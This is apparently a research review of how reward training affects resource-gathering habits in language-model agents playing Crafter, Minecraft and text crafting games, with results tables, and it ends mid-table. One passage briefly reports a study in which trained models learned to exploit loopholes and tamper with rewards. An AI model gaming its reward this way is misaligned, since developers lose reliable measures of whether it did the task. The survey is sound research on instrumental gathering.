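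More information does not always help. In *Better, Faster, Stronger*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini the full history of each Crafter episode and a richer description of its surroundings than *BALROG* provides, but every method they tried, including plain prompting, ended below 30% mean progress. Some of these methods let the agent build a library of small programs, so that a single call could carry out a whole routine, such as travelling to a resource. Such an agent can follow a stored gathering routine without reasoning through each step again, and without any change to its weights.

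### AgentOdyssey's generated games

A language model may know Crafter's recipes from pretraining, and the goal there never changes during an episode. *AgentOdyssey* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced games with recipes that models should not already know and goals that change during an episode. Its system uses a language model to write the places, objects, characters, rules and quests of a text game, then runs the game to find and repair errors. Before play, the researchers quizzed language models on each game's recipes and layout and discarded any game on which the models did too well.

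The agent reads a description of its surroundings and writes a command, such as picking up an object, crafting or attacking. The main quest has stages that the agent must complete in order, and most of the games also have side quests that it can take up at any time. An object found early may become an ingredient much later. The main score is the number of completed stages. The agent also earns supplementary points for side quests, for new areas, and for the first time it crafts each kind of object or defeats each kind of enemy. As in TextCraft, picking things up earns no points in itself.

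Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of giving an agent memory. A long-context agent keeps its entire history in context, a short-term-memory agent keeps only its last few steps, and a retrieval agent stores everything in a database and looks up a few relevant entries before each move. The researchers ran GPT-5 in six games for up to 500 steps with long context, with short-term memory, and with retrieval plus short-term memory.

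| Game (stages in main quest) | Long context | Retrieval and short-term memory | Short-term memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remnant (24) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mark (17) | 17 | 11 | 11 |
| Metropolis (21) | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Saltglass (8) | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Quarantine (28) | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| Robot Kingdom (21) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean share completed | 47.7% | 30.0% | 24.1% |

The long-context agent finished Mark, a deliberately easier game, in 192 steps. In Remnant, it completed 3 stages, while the human baseline completed 9. Claude Opus 4.6 did best among the other models Zhang and colleagues tried in Remnant, but also fell short of the human baseline.

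### Gathering too little

Zhang and colleagues inspected the records of play and report that agents often passed up objects unrelated to the current quest, even when those objects were ingredients for something important later. They call this exploration myopic because it leaves the agent without materials it will need. This is the opposite of a reinforced default, since the agents followed their current goal so narrowly that they gathered too little.

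The game Remnant has 83 kinds of object, and the long-context GPT-5 agent acquired 18 of them. The 13 GPT-5 agents differed in their memory and in whether they wrote reflections or summaries. Eight of them crafted nothing in 500 steps. The human baseline is 11 different crafted objects.

Besides short-sightedness, a lack of knowledge about the game may explain why models leave useful objects behind. GPT-5 answered about a third of the multiple-choice questions on Remnant correctly before playing, and an agent that does not know an object is an ingredient has little reason to pick it up. Memory also made a large difference. GPT-5 acquired 2 kinds of object with no record of earlier steps, 17 with the last ten steps in view, and 18 with either the last twenty steps or its full history. But it completed only one stage of the quest with twenty steps in view, compared with three with its full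 history, so it evidently also needed to remember what the objects were for.

These findings make it harder to distinguish goal-conditional gathering from a reinforced default. If training in such a game made an agent pick up more objects that its current quest did not require, some of this might be foresight, because a later stage will need them. The agent's goal should therefore include the later stages it has reason to expect. An agent with foresight would take likely ingredients and leave objects with no foreseeable use, whereas an agent gathering by default would continue even when no present or later goal could benefit. A measure of excess gathering would have to compare what the agent took with what its goals required, because counts of the kinds of object acquired cannot separate foresight from a default.

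### Failing to change course

Zhang and colleagues also found that agents handled changes of goal badly. The agents could carry out an immediate subgoal but often failed to return to the main objective afterwards, and their written reasoning showed little sign of deliberately switching goals. Some agents kept repeating nearly the same actions and explanations despite error messages. Even long-context agents did this when the earlier errors were still in their context.

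Even before any reinforcement in the game, an agent can therefore fail to change course after it gets a new goal. Suppose an agent has to collect five logs and then deliver a message. If it loses count, or does not register that the subgoal is complete, it may keep collecting logs that its goal no longer requires. A default reinforced by rewards for wood would lead to the same behavior, but in this case no such reward caused it.

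The evidence for this is qualitative, since Zhang and colleagues identified the pattern by reading records of play and did not publish how often an agent missed a switch. Side-quest scores measure this only indirectly, because an agent can also fail a side quest that is too difficult for it. The long-context GPT-5 agent completed two side quests in Remnant, compared with a human baseline of eight. The models are also no longer the newest, and current ones may switch goals more reliably, given how far Crafter scores have risen.

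In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues define a related problem, goal drift, as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They note that the shift can be gradual and cause only subtle changes in behaviour. A drifting agent leaves a goal that still applies, while the worry about wood is that an agent keeps pursuing a goal that no longer does. One agent could show both problems in a long game, and neither requires training in the game.

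The baseline determines how much of a later result training could explain. Suppose a model gathers needless wood after a change of goal in 20% of episodes before fine-tuning and in 25% afterwards. Only the increase of 5 percentage points could be an effect of training. If the model had started at 0%, the whole 25% could be. Testing only the fine-tuned model would give 25% in both cases.

### Comparing finished models

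Researchers can also look for an effect of reinforcement by comparing how two finished models, one whose developers relied heavily on reinforcement and one trained mainly on human preferences between answers, respond to prompts about instrumental goals. These are goals that help with many other goals, such as acquiring resources. If the first model pursues them more often, reinforcement might seem to be the reason.

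The comparison cannot establish this. Let A and B be the rates at which the two models gather needlessly. The difference between the finished models is

A_after − B_after = (A_before − B_before) + (change in A − change in B).

Only the last bracket concerns training, and the comparison does not separate it from the first. The models may have differed from the start in size, pretraining data or ability to follow instructions. The last bracket also covers all of the two models' training, and reinforcement is only one part of that. Preference training often uses reinforcement too, with a reward based on which answers people prefer, so the contrast may be between two kinds of reward.

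The results from Remnant show how large such differences can be between models with no training in the game. Which model gathered more kinds of object depended on the memory arrangement. Without memory, GPT-5 acquired 2 kinds and the smaller GPT-5-mini acquired 10. With their full histories in view, GPT-5 acquired 18 and GPT-5-mini 14.

A study that trains its own models can avoid the problem by measuring each model before and after training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trains models on four games with deliberate loopholes and reports that the models often learned to exploit them. Those games concern flaws such as misleading measures of success and rewards that a model can tamper with, so they do not show whether gathering becomes a default.

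Zhang and colleagues address gathering more directly. They also let Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, play Remnant while PPO updated a small set of added weights. When trained with 16 environments, the model acquired 6 kinds of object without short-term memory and 9 with it, compared with 3 and 6 for the nearest counterparts without updates. A PPO version without the 16 environments acquired only 1. Both increases of three are no larger than the difference between identical runs of a GPT-5 retrieval agent, which acquired 6, 6 and 3 kinds of object in three runs. Even a reliable increase would not show whether the model had learned to collect what its quest required or simply to pick up more.

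## Training language models in Crafter and Minecraft

Reward training in Crafter and Minecraft has produced much larger gains than the PPO run in Remnant. In these runs, the language model itself chooses the actions. In *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model only suggests goals to a separate agent that learns from the game.

Crafter's goal never changes, so training there cannot reveal whether a model gathers resources because the goal requires them or because training has reinforced gathering as a default, but it can show whether gathering still depends on a written plan after practice. The Minecraft runs give each task a different goal and use no written plans.

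### Leaving the plan optional

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues let one language model decide at every step whether to plan. Each reply must contain an action. To plan, the model writes a plan in ordinary English between two tags before the action, and the plan stays in its context until it writes another. The model chooses to plan by opening its reply with the first tag, without a second model or a fixed schedule.

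They describe the choice as a trade-off. The benefit of planning is the future reward the agent can expect to gain by replacing its old plan:

A_plan = E[ V(c, p_new) − V(c, p_old) ],

where c is everything in the model's context and V is the reward it can expect from there while following a given plan. The cost has three parts: the tokens in the plan, the time it takes to write, and the instability that comes from changing course too often. Time costs nothing in Crafter because the game waits for the player. Instability needs no separate charge, since an agent that keeps changing its mind will earn less reward anyway. That leaves the tokens, so training maximises the expected total over an episode of

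R_task − d × C_tokens,

where d is 1 at steps where the agent writes a plan and 0 elsewhere, and C_tokens grows with the plan's length. The researchers could also set this cost to zero, and they tried several values.

An experiment before any training tested how often a model should plan. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, without fine-tuning, played 100 games of Crafter under each of several planning schedules. It scored 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step. Planning at every step used 38,836 output tokens on average, more than three times as many as planning every four steps. The scores appear to be fractions of the maximum reward, in which case 0.379 corresponds to about eight achievements.

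Paglieri and colleagues attribute the decline in performance at the highest planning frequencies to instability. Their evidence comes from a second task, in which the agent searches for a target in a partly visible network of nodes. Agents that planned at every step returned most often to the node they had just left, and agents that never planned also did so often. Before they trained it, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did sharply worse in Crafter the more it planned. Asking models to plan only when necessary did not work reliably either, because they tended to settle into planning always or never.

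### Four training runs

To teach the smaller model when to plan, Paglieri and colleagues first had the 70-billion-parameter model play 1,024 games. It planned every 2 to 12 steps, and the researchers used 16 prompts to elicit different kinds of plan, such as the next subgoal, a comparison of possible approaches or a way to find missing information. They then trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reproduce the plans and actions from these games, and another to reproduce the same actions with all the plans deleted.

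The models were then trained with PPO in four conditions. Two started from these supervised copies and two from the original model. In each pair, one agent could plan and the other could only act.

| Starting model | May it plan? | Score before PPO | Score after PPO | Output tokens after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | not listed | 0.274 | 505 |
| Original | Yes | not listed | 0.210 | 10,819 |
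| Supervised on actions | No | 0.286 | 0.298 | 878 |
| Supervised on plans and actions | Yes | 0.343 | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Without supervised preparation, the agent that was allowed to plan scored lower than the agent that only acted, and wrote about twenty times as much text. The likely reason is that reward updates can only strengthen behavior the model already produces, and this model's plans mostly harmed its play, so there was little good planning to strengthen. PPO evidently had not removed the bad plans by the end of the run either.

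The prepared planner scored slightly higher than the best schedule for the 70-billion-parameter model, 0.387 against 0.379, and generated 85% fewer tokens. The comparison has no margins of error, so the difference in score is too small to rely on, but the reduction in tokens is much more certain.

The middle columns are more relevant to the question about wood. Before PPO, the copy trained on plans already scored 0.057 higher than the copy trained on actions alone, although both had imitated the same play. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that a stated reason makes the next action easier to predict and therefore easier to learn. PPO then added 0.044 to the score of the copy trained on plans and 0.012 to the other's. Much of the final agent's ability to gather may therefore come from imitating the teacher, and a smaller part from reward. A researcher who finds that such an agent gathers by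 default would also have to test the supervised copy before attributing the habit to reinforcement.

The researchers also asked another language model, GPT-5 mini, to judge the plans from 100 games. PPO raised the share of plans that the agent completed within 15 steps from 16% to 20%, and the share that it suitably replaced from 35% to 41%. These shares may overlap, because the researchers told the judge to accept a new plan either when the old one was complete or when something unexpected had happened, such as a new threat or a fall in health.

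An agent that stops collecting wood when a zombie appears can abandon a plan. But the reward already favoured doing so, since losing health reduces the reward and a dead agent earns nothing more. The agent never had to stop gathering because a new goal had made gathering pointless.

Some of this behaviour depended on the training settings. At first, Paglieri and colleagues also penalised invalid actions, very long replies and frequent planning. The agents often stopped planning altogether in response, so the researchers dropped these penalties for the main runs. They kept a common safeguard, a penalty with a listed weight of 0.05 on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model's predictions and those of the model that PPO started from.

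In a separate sweep of five KL penalty weights, however, 0.1 worked best. At 0.05, the agent came to plan only once, at the start of the game. At 0.3, it stayed so close to its starting point that it kept attempting invalid actions. The sweep lasted only 200,000 steps and omitted the usual gradual increase in the learning rate, which may be why 0.05 caused problems there but apparently not in the main runs. A researcher who sees written plans disappear during training has to consider the KL penalty before concluding that the agent no longer needs them.

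The discount factor was 1, so collecting unneeded wood could lower the agent's return only by using up time.

### When plans become expensive

In a further experiment, Paglieri and colleagues subtracted either 0.001 or 0.005 from the agent's reward for every token of its plans. A 100-token plan therefore reduced the reward by 0.1 or 0.5, compared with the 1 the agent could earn from an achievement. The agents planned less often and wrote shorter plans, but their scores hardly changed. The researchers take this to suggest that trained agents begin to internalise planning, so that the model does in its weights the reasoning it used to write out.

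Of the Crafter results, this one best fits the idea that planned gathering becomes a habit, but other explanations also fit. The plans may have contained padding, and a short instruction to get wood for a table may guide the agent as well as a full paragraph. Plans grew shorter and rarer even without the penalty. The model may also have absorbed the useful reasoning into its weights during supervised training, when it learned to predict the teacher's plans. In that case, PPO removed text the model no longer needed.

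The four training runs show that plans helped at some point, but not when. The agent that had never learned from plans finished at 0.298, well below the planner's 0.387, despite PPO training in the same game. A more direct check would be to prevent the agent trained under the higher planning penalty from writing any plans and see whether its score fell. A drop would mean that its remaining short plans still helped. Paglieri and colleagues report no such check and offer internalisation as a suggestion.

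If they are right, the agent now collects wood without first writing that it needs wood for a pickaxe. It would no longer plan its gathering explicitly, but its weights could hold either of two rules instead. Under the first, the agent works out what the goal needs and gathers accordingly. Under the second, it issues the command to collect wood whenever it sees a tree and has no wood in its inventory. Crafter's single goal does not favour either rule, and the token penalty gives the agent no incentive to keep the first.

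Since Crafter's reward rules out endless hoarding, a default of the second kind would probably depend on what the agent was carrying. The agent might collect a few pieces of wood at the start of a game, whatever the goal, and then move on.

### Plans written by people

Paglieri and colleagues also replaced the agent's own plans with human-written ones. They found that the prepared agent followed these more consistently after PPO than before, and made fewer mistakes in combat. They give no score for this, so the claim is based on their observation of play.

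In the most successful game, the agent followed human plans to go east to look for iron, then to a suitable place for a table and furnace, and finally to craft an iron pickaxe and collect a diamond. Getting such a game took about 20 attempts. No agent collected a diamond when playing alone, even in the best of 100 games. In another example, a person told the agent to enter a cave and close the opening with a block of stone to survive the night. It did so, although the researchers had not seen any agent build a shelter during training.

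The agent built the shelter by following a plan that named an unfamiliar combination of actions. This is evidence against the most rigid kind of reinforced default, in which the agent would gather resources regardless of what its context said. PPO also made the agent follow such plans more closely, which suggests that training on reward does not necessarily reduce play to a fixed routine.

The extent of this depends on what the plans required. None of the human plans in the paper included an instruction to stop gathering, walk past a useful material, or pursue a goal for which materials were no help. The diamond plans required things that the reward also encouraged, so an agent would have collected the iron whether it was following the plan or its habits. Even the shelter required a block of stone, and placing a stone is one of Crafter's achievements.

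Another problem is that the person's words replaced the agent's own plan. When the agent has a new goal and no person to help, it has to write the plan itself. Suppose the prompt says only to drink from the lake, but the agent plans to collect wood first because its successful plans have usually begun that way. Following plans more closely would then make it more likely to collect the wood. A test that supplies a good plan would miss this habit, because the habit affects how the agent writes plans.

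### A small model that outgrew its teacher

The Llama agents probably had a head start in Crafter from earlier training on text about Minecraft. In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin and colleagues removed that advantage by starting with a 5-million-parameter model with random weights, which could learn about the game only from its teacher's records or its own play.

The teacher, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote a short reason and then an action at each step. The student learned to reproduce 20,949 of these responses, taken from 96 game worlds, and then trained on its own attempts with PPO. The teacher averaged 12 achievements per game. The student passed that level between 4 and 6 million steps into PPO and eventually reached 14.3.

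That figure comes from the student's attempts during training. A second version of the agent, described below, averaged 15.4 in training and scored 15.03 in a separate evaluation in 128 worlds after 50 million steps. The small difference makes it unlikely that memorising worlds raised the training figures much, though the plain PPO agent was not evaluated this way.

The plain PPO agent's writing got worse as its score rose. Sorokin and colleagues gave different versions of the student the same 64 prompts and checked the responses for repetition.

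| Version | Steps of training by reward | Responses with more than one action marker | Repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0 | 0 of 64 | 0.6% |
| Plain PPO | 29.4 million | 46 of 64 | 19.9% |
| PPO with reasoning alignment | 15.9 million | 2 of 64 | 0.5% |

A response should contain the marker that introduces its action exactly once, so most of the plain PPO agent's responses were no longer in the correct format. This is to be expected because the reward depends only on the action, not the explanation.

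The second version uses reasoning alignment, which trains the student's explanations in two ways. During PPO, it penalises the student when its predictions for the explanatory text move away from those of a frozen copy from the supervised stage. At intervals, it also retrains the student on the teacher's responses, with a separate penalty that protects the actions the student has learned. For these responses, the teacher receives extra instructions to state its immediate objective, check the inventory and prerequisites, and explain the action.

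The aligned student wrote almost as cleanly as the supervised one and finished about one achievement ahead of plain PPO after the same amount of play. In the repetition test, however, the plain PPO agent had trained for almost twice as long, which may explain some of its extra repetition. Alignment also lowered success from 93.3% to 83.3% in a household task where the agent had to ask clarifying questions.

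For planned gathering, the plain PPO agent gives some independent support to Paglieri and colleagues' idea that a trained agent can play without much of its written reasoning. It improved at a game that involves a lot of gathering while its explanations got worse, and no penalty on tokens caused this decline. The support is only partial because four-fifths of the agent's four-word sequences were not repeats, and one clear mention of a pickaxe among them could still have guided the action.

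The aligned agent writes cleaner explanations, but they are no better as evidence of why it gathers. Its training rewarded explanations like the teacher's, whether or not they influenced its actions. If the agent had learned to gather wood by default, it might still write that it needed wood for a table, because the teacher would have written that. Sorokin and colleagues say they did not measure whether alignment improved the meaning of the explanations, and repetition counts cannot measure this.

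Another version, with 12.6 million parameters, played from images. It averaged 8.96 achievements after imitation and 18.48 after 50 million decisions in the game. After 100 million, it collected a diamond in 29% of episodes, compared with 12% of the human games that Hafner recorded. After one billion, it averaged 19.19 achievements.

This agent sees the screen, its own notes and a list of the achievements it has already completed. The list changes what is worth doing next, so it is the closest thing to a changing goal in any of these Crafter runs. An agent that used the list well would collect a sapling once and then leave saplings alone unless it needed food. The published results count only achievements, so they don't show whether the agent does this.

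### Testing with an instruction and without one

All these agents had one goal, to unlock as much as possible. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback*, tested Crafter agents both on that goal and on specific instructions. They trained the agents only with supervised fine-tuning, so any habit the agents showed would come from imitation. Using both kinds of test can still help separate gathering on request from gathering in general.

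Their method works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o explores Crafter with only a loose aim, at first simply to survive.
2. A program watches for changes in the player's status, inventory or surroundings. When it detects one, it keeps the last four steps that led up to it.
3. GPT-4o writes a short instruction that fits those steps, such as collecting wood.
4. A smaller model learns to produce the steps when it receives the instruction.
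5. GPT-4o reviews the smaller model's play and advises on what to explore in the next round.

Because the instruction comes after the behaviour, it usually describes something the game allows. The researchers judged 70% of the resulting Crafter examples valid, compared with less than 30% when GPT-4o proposed tasks before exploring. The procedure should also favour gathering that depends on the goal. The training examples pair collecting wood with an instruction to collect wood, and drinking with an instruction to drink, and the four-step limit cuts off most of what the explorer gathered incidentally.

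In the instructed test, the model received one of Crafter's 22 tasks, along with any tools or materials the task required, and had ten tries. A task counted as learned if the model succeeded in at least five. In the open-ended test, the model started with nothing, and its score was the share of the 22 achievements it unlocked in an episode.

| Model | Tasks learned, before and after | Open-ended progress, before and after |
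|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 → 15 | 11.6% → 30.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 7 → 14 | 11.4% → 31.9% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 15 | 35.5% |

The progress figures from the open-ended test cannot show whether the models gather resources without being given a goal. Yang and colleagues describe the test as having no task instruction, but its prompt includes an instruction to advance by "strategically collecting resources", crafting tools and overcoming challenges. An agent that gathers wood after reading this is following the prompt.

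The instructed test comes closer to answering the question because several of its 22 tasks require no wood, including drinking, sleeping, hunting a cow and collecting a sapling. Records of individual attempts would show whether the trained models chopped trees on the way to water, but the published result is only the number of tasks learned.

In one example, an early version of the trained model was asked to make a stone sword. It put down a table and then kept choosing "Do", the command that collects materials, instead of the command to make the sword. The version from the next round made the sword. Yang and colleagues attribute the error to a failure to understand how crafting works, and a single example gives little reason to read more into it. It does illustrate how a model could repeat a practised gathering action while pursuing another goal simply because it lacks skill, a problem that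 further training may fix.

In another example, the Llama model was told to collect iron with a block of stone in the way. The untrained model moved about at random, but after training it mined the stone and took the iron. Counting unrequested materials as errors would have penalized the model for mining the stone, although it had to do so to reach the iron.

### Minecraft with a named goal

In *GROW*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to a Minecraft agent that sees the game's image and controls the keyboard and mouse. The agent is Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. Each prompt names the current task and asks for only the next four control steps, which cover a fifth of a second of play, so the agent writes no plans or reasoning.

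The model first learned from 3 million examples of human play. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on only eight tasks: mining diorite and birch logs, crafting a furnace and an iron pickaxe, smelting gold, cooking pork, and killing a skeleton and a blaze. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. The test set contained more than 800 tasks in the same three categories: mining, crafting and combat.

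Standard GRPO treats a complete attempt as one long piece of text, which quickly becomes too long when every step includes an image. Wu, Luo and colleagues therefore split each attempt into separate decisions. If attempt i succeeds after H decisions, decision t receives the credit

r = γ^(H − t),

with γ set to 0.995, and every decision in a failed attempt receives 0. The advantage of a decision is its credit minus the mean over all decisions in the group's eight attempts, divided by their standard deviation. The comparison is looser than in ordinary GRPO, because the decisions come from different moments and different views of the game. In a simplified analysis that gives all attempts the same length, the researchers show that the objective still favours successful attempts over failed ones, with an added preference for decisions near the end of a success.

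Discounting the reward by a factor γ at each decision favors faster success, which a plain 0-or-1 reward does not. Suppose one attempt reaches its goal in 100 decisions, while another spends 20 decisions collecting a log it doesn't need and then reaches the goal in 100 more. With γ at 0.995, the first decision receives 0.609 in the direct attempt and 0.551 in the detour, so the update favors the direct route. Discounting also reduces the credit for the early gathering that a long task needs. Average success on crafting tasks was 34.9% with γ at 0.9, compared with 68.4% at 0.995.

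Reinforcement improved the agent well beyond the eight tasks.

| Task group | Trained tasks, before and after reinforcement | Other tasks, before and after reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 35.0% → 90.0% | 41.9% → 59.2% |
| Crafting and smelting | 10.0% → 92.5% | 21.3% → 68.2% |
| Combat | 45.0% → 85.0% | 19.8% → 47.5% |

These averages combine tasks with very different results. The standard deviations after training range from 29 to 37 percentage points for the untrained tasks, and the trained groups contain only two or four tasks each.

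The results show that an agent can change its behavior to suit the goal without writing out its reasoning. With the same weights, it mines birch when the prompt names birch and fights a blaze when the prompt names a blaze, with high success at both. So if the Crafter agents' plans did move into their weights, that alone would not be evidence that training had reinforced gathering as a default. Gathering can still depend on the goal after an agent stops writing plans, at least when training includes different goals.

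Training also gave the agent little opportunity to develop a default habit of mining. Six of the eight tasks require something other than mining, and each starts with a preset scenario and resources, so the agent seldom has to collect materials before crafting. A strong mining habit would have interfered with combat, but success on unfamiliar combat tasks more than doubled. A weak habit could have persisted, because an agent that hits a nearby tree a few times before drawing its sword may still kill the target in time.

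Wu, Luo and colleagues asked the agent to craft a cake with many irrelevant items in the inventory and recipe book. It succeeded in 2% of tries before reinforcement fine-tuning and 50% after. The agent already had the materials and only had to pick the right recipe on a cluttered screen. The result therefore shows that reward can improve an agent's attention to the named item, but not that the agent would avoid gathering useless resources.

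The clearest warning about gathering comes from supervised training, before any reward is used. Wu, Luo and colleagues labeled recordings of human play by looking for changes such as a new item in the inventory and naming the preceding stretch after the change. Stone mining made up 39.45% of the data, probably because players dig through a lot of stone on the way to other things. This imbalance damaged the supervised model and held back the reinforcement learning that followed, until the researchers removed much of the excess. They do not describe what the damaged model did. It may have mined stone when the prompt asked for something else, which would mean it had learned by imitation to gather by default, or it may have had too few examples of everything else.

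## Training in text crafting games, and what carries over to other tasks

Each TextCraft task has its own target, so the materials an agent needs vary by task. A record of play contains enough information to distinguish useful gathering from waste. The published training studies report how often agents succeeded, but not how much of their gathering was useful. One also reports how agents trained in TextCraft performed at shopping, answering questions and household chores.

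### How a training run works

*AgentGym-RL*, a 2025 framework by Xi and colleagues, runs a batch of attempts in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. In TextCraft, an attempt earns a reward of 1 if the agent crafts the target item and 0 if it runs out of turns. These rewards are used to update the model, which then plays the next batch.

Turn limits differ between studies. Xi and colleagues (2026) allowed 15 turns per attempt in training, with eight attempts per task. *From Outcomes to Actions*, a 2026 paper on a method for crediting single actions, also uses eight attempts per task but allows 30 turns in each.

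All these runs start from Qwen2.5 instruction-following models with 3 or 7 billion parameters and skip supervised training on recorded play. If a TextCraft agent gathers differently after training, it did not learn the difference by imitation. This makes the runs easier to interpret than the Llama runs in Crafter, where much of the skill came from imitating a teacher.

### A turn limit that grows

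*AgentGym-RL* also introduced ScalingInter-RL, a schedule that starts training with a low turn limit and raises the limit by δ each time a set number of training steps has passed.

Results from a search task motivated the schedule. Agents allowed 10 turns from the start earned more reward early on than agents limited to 5, but their performance then collapsed. Xi and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy updates, difficulty telling which actions helped, and overfitting to spurious behaviours. The agents limited to 5 turns learned steadily but stopped improving. Raising the limit during training avoided both problems. The paper demonstrates the collapse only in the search task, so it may not happen in TextCraft.

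A growing limit should discourage needless gathering most early in training, when a wasted turn is most likely to make the agent miss its reward. After the limit rises, the agent might stay economical, or it might start wasting turns once doing so no longer affects its reward. The results count only successes, so they don't show which happens.

| Model | Depth 1 (31 tasks) | Depth 2 (41) | Depth 3 (25) | Depth 4 (3) | All 100 |
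|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 35.5% | 7.3% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 100% | 90.2% | 28% | 0% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 80.7% | 41.5% | 0% | 0% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 100% | 97.6% | 72% | 0% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with growing limit | 100% | 97.6% | 76% | 33.3% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, prompted only | 100% | 100% | 84% | 0% | 93% |

The published percentages imply that the growing limit gained only two tasks in TextCraft, one at depth 3 and one at depth 4. The paper describes the depth 4 result as unique robustness, but it amounts to one task solved out of three, and the untrained Qwen3-8B also solved one.

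The evidence for the gain from training itself is much stronger. The 7-billion-parameter model solved none of the 25 tasks at depth 3 before training and 18 afterwards. A fixed gathering routine couldn't achieve this, because different targets need different raw materials, which the agent has to work out from the recipes. The trained agents must therefore gather what the goal requires most of the time, though they could also gather other things.

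Six prompted models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each solved 21 of the 25 tasks at depth 3. Such different models are unlikely to get the same score by chance, so the other four tasks may share some obstacle unrelated to planning. If so, the trained agent's score of 18 is closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

The training algorithm also mattered a lot for the smaller model. Xi and colleagues compared GRPO with REINFORCE++, another method that needs no value-predicting model. In TextCraft, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 75% with GRPO and 28% with REINFORCE++, while the 7-billion-parameter model reached 83% and 73%. The 83% is hard to reconcile with the 89% in the table above, also for a 7-billion-parameter model after ordinary reward training. If the two figures come from separate runs, results can vary by roughly six points without any change of method.

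The paper describes one failure similar to the worry about wood. On web tasks, trained agents reached the right page but then clicked repeatedly, hovered and scrolled for no purpose, which kept them from extracting the information they needed. Reward training evidently did not remove these wasted actions, but the agents may have already had the habit before training, since the paper gives two examples and no count from before training.

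### Credit for single actions

An outcome reward gives a needless "get" command the same credit as the commands that produced the target. In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to score each action separately by looking back at successful attempts.

Their complaint about GRPO is that it keeps the same baseline throughout an attempt. Suppose an agent completes a task half the time, but 95% of the time once it holds the right materials. At that point the sensible baseline is 0.95, while GRPO still uses 0.5. The extra noise in the update is

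E[‖g‖²] × (b − b*)²,

where g is the gradient of the action's log-probability, b is the baseline in use and b* is the baseline that would make the noise smallest. In practice, b* is roughly the chance of success from the current situation. Here the gap is 0.45, and its square is about 0.2. Long tasks give the chance of success more opportunity to move away from where it started, and the researchers measured a widening gap when they allowed more turns in a search task. PPO's value-predicting model can follow these changes, but it needs time to learn them.

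Their method, Hindsight Policy Optimization, adds a second signal to GRPO:

1. The program collects steps from successful attempts. The online version takes them from the current batch. The offline version uses eight stored successes per task, all produced by the model before training.
2. An encoder, a small model that turns text into a list of numbers, places each step and its context in a space where similar meanings lie close together.
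3. The program finds the scoring function that best separates successful steps from current ones, meaning that it makes the average score of the successful steps exceed the average of the current steps by as much as possible. The scores of two steps may not differ by more than the distance between them.
4. It rescales the scores into a step-level advantage, A_step, and combines this with the ordinary GRPO advantage, A_attempt:

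A = (A_attempt + ω × A_step) / (1 + ω).

Jiang and colleagues set ω to 0.5. In a successful attempt with an advantage of +1, a needless "get" with a step score of −1 then receives (1 − 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.33, while a useful step with a score of +1 receives 1. The update still reinforces the needless command, but only a third as much as the useful step.

The difference is bigger when every attempt in a group takes the same unneeded log. Under GRPO, the pushes from successes and failures then cancel. With step scores, a score of −1 would still leave a push of about −0.33 in every attempt, so training would discourage taking the log even though no attempt had skipped it.

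This works only if the log scores badly, and the method scores an action by its resemblance to what happens in successful attempts, not by whether it was necessary. If the stored successes contain the same useless log, the score is unlikely to be negative. It could even be positive, because successes tend to be short and one log makes up a larger share of their steps. In the offline version, the stored examples come from the untrained model and never change, so if the agent dropped a bad habit during training, they would pull it back towards that habit.

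The encoder could also fail to distinguish taking a log to make planks from taking a log when the target needs no wood, because the command is the same and the text is very similar. If it places the two close together, the rule in step 3 forces their scores to be close too.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14% | 42% |
| PPO | 76% | 89% |
| GRPO | 81% | 87% |
| Hindsight, online | 84% | 93% |
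| Hindsight, offline | 86% | 93% |

These are success rates in TextCraft. The untrained scores match those in *AgentGym-RL*, which suggests that Jiang and colleagues used the same 100 test tasks. If so, the lead over GRPO is three to six tasks. They give no margins of error for TextCraft. They tested a checkpoint every 50 steps and reported the best one, which probably makes all the trained scores somewhat too high. The improvement was more consistent in the question-answering task, where they averaged three runs.

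When the researchers inspected individual scores, they found that redundant and uninformative steps generally scored low. Their published example is a question about which of two documentaries came first. The agent's first search scored 0.424 and its second 0.218. Its final reply gave the correct year but scored −0.472, perhaps because it lacked the usual answer format, so evidently a useful action can also score low. Counting "get" commands before and after training would be a better way to check whether the method makes agents waste fewer steps.

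### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The 2026 study by Xi and colleagues is the broadest test of what such training carries over. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in five environments:

- TextCraft.
- WebShop, where the agent searches a simulated shop and clicks on products.
- SearchQA, where it answers questions with the help of a search engine.
- ALFWorld, a household in text where it finds, moves, heats and cleans things.
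- BabyAI, the grid world, which gives the agent a list of available actions.

They first looked at transfer within each environment, splitting its tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded in eight attempts. TextCraft had 235 easy and 209 hard tasks for training, and 57 easy and 43 hard ones for testing. The scores are percentages averaged over eight attempts at each test task.

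| TextCraft training | 3B: easy | 3B: hard | 3B: all | 7B: easy | 7B: hard | 7B: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 2.3 | 14.5 | 46.9 | 16.0 | 33.6 |
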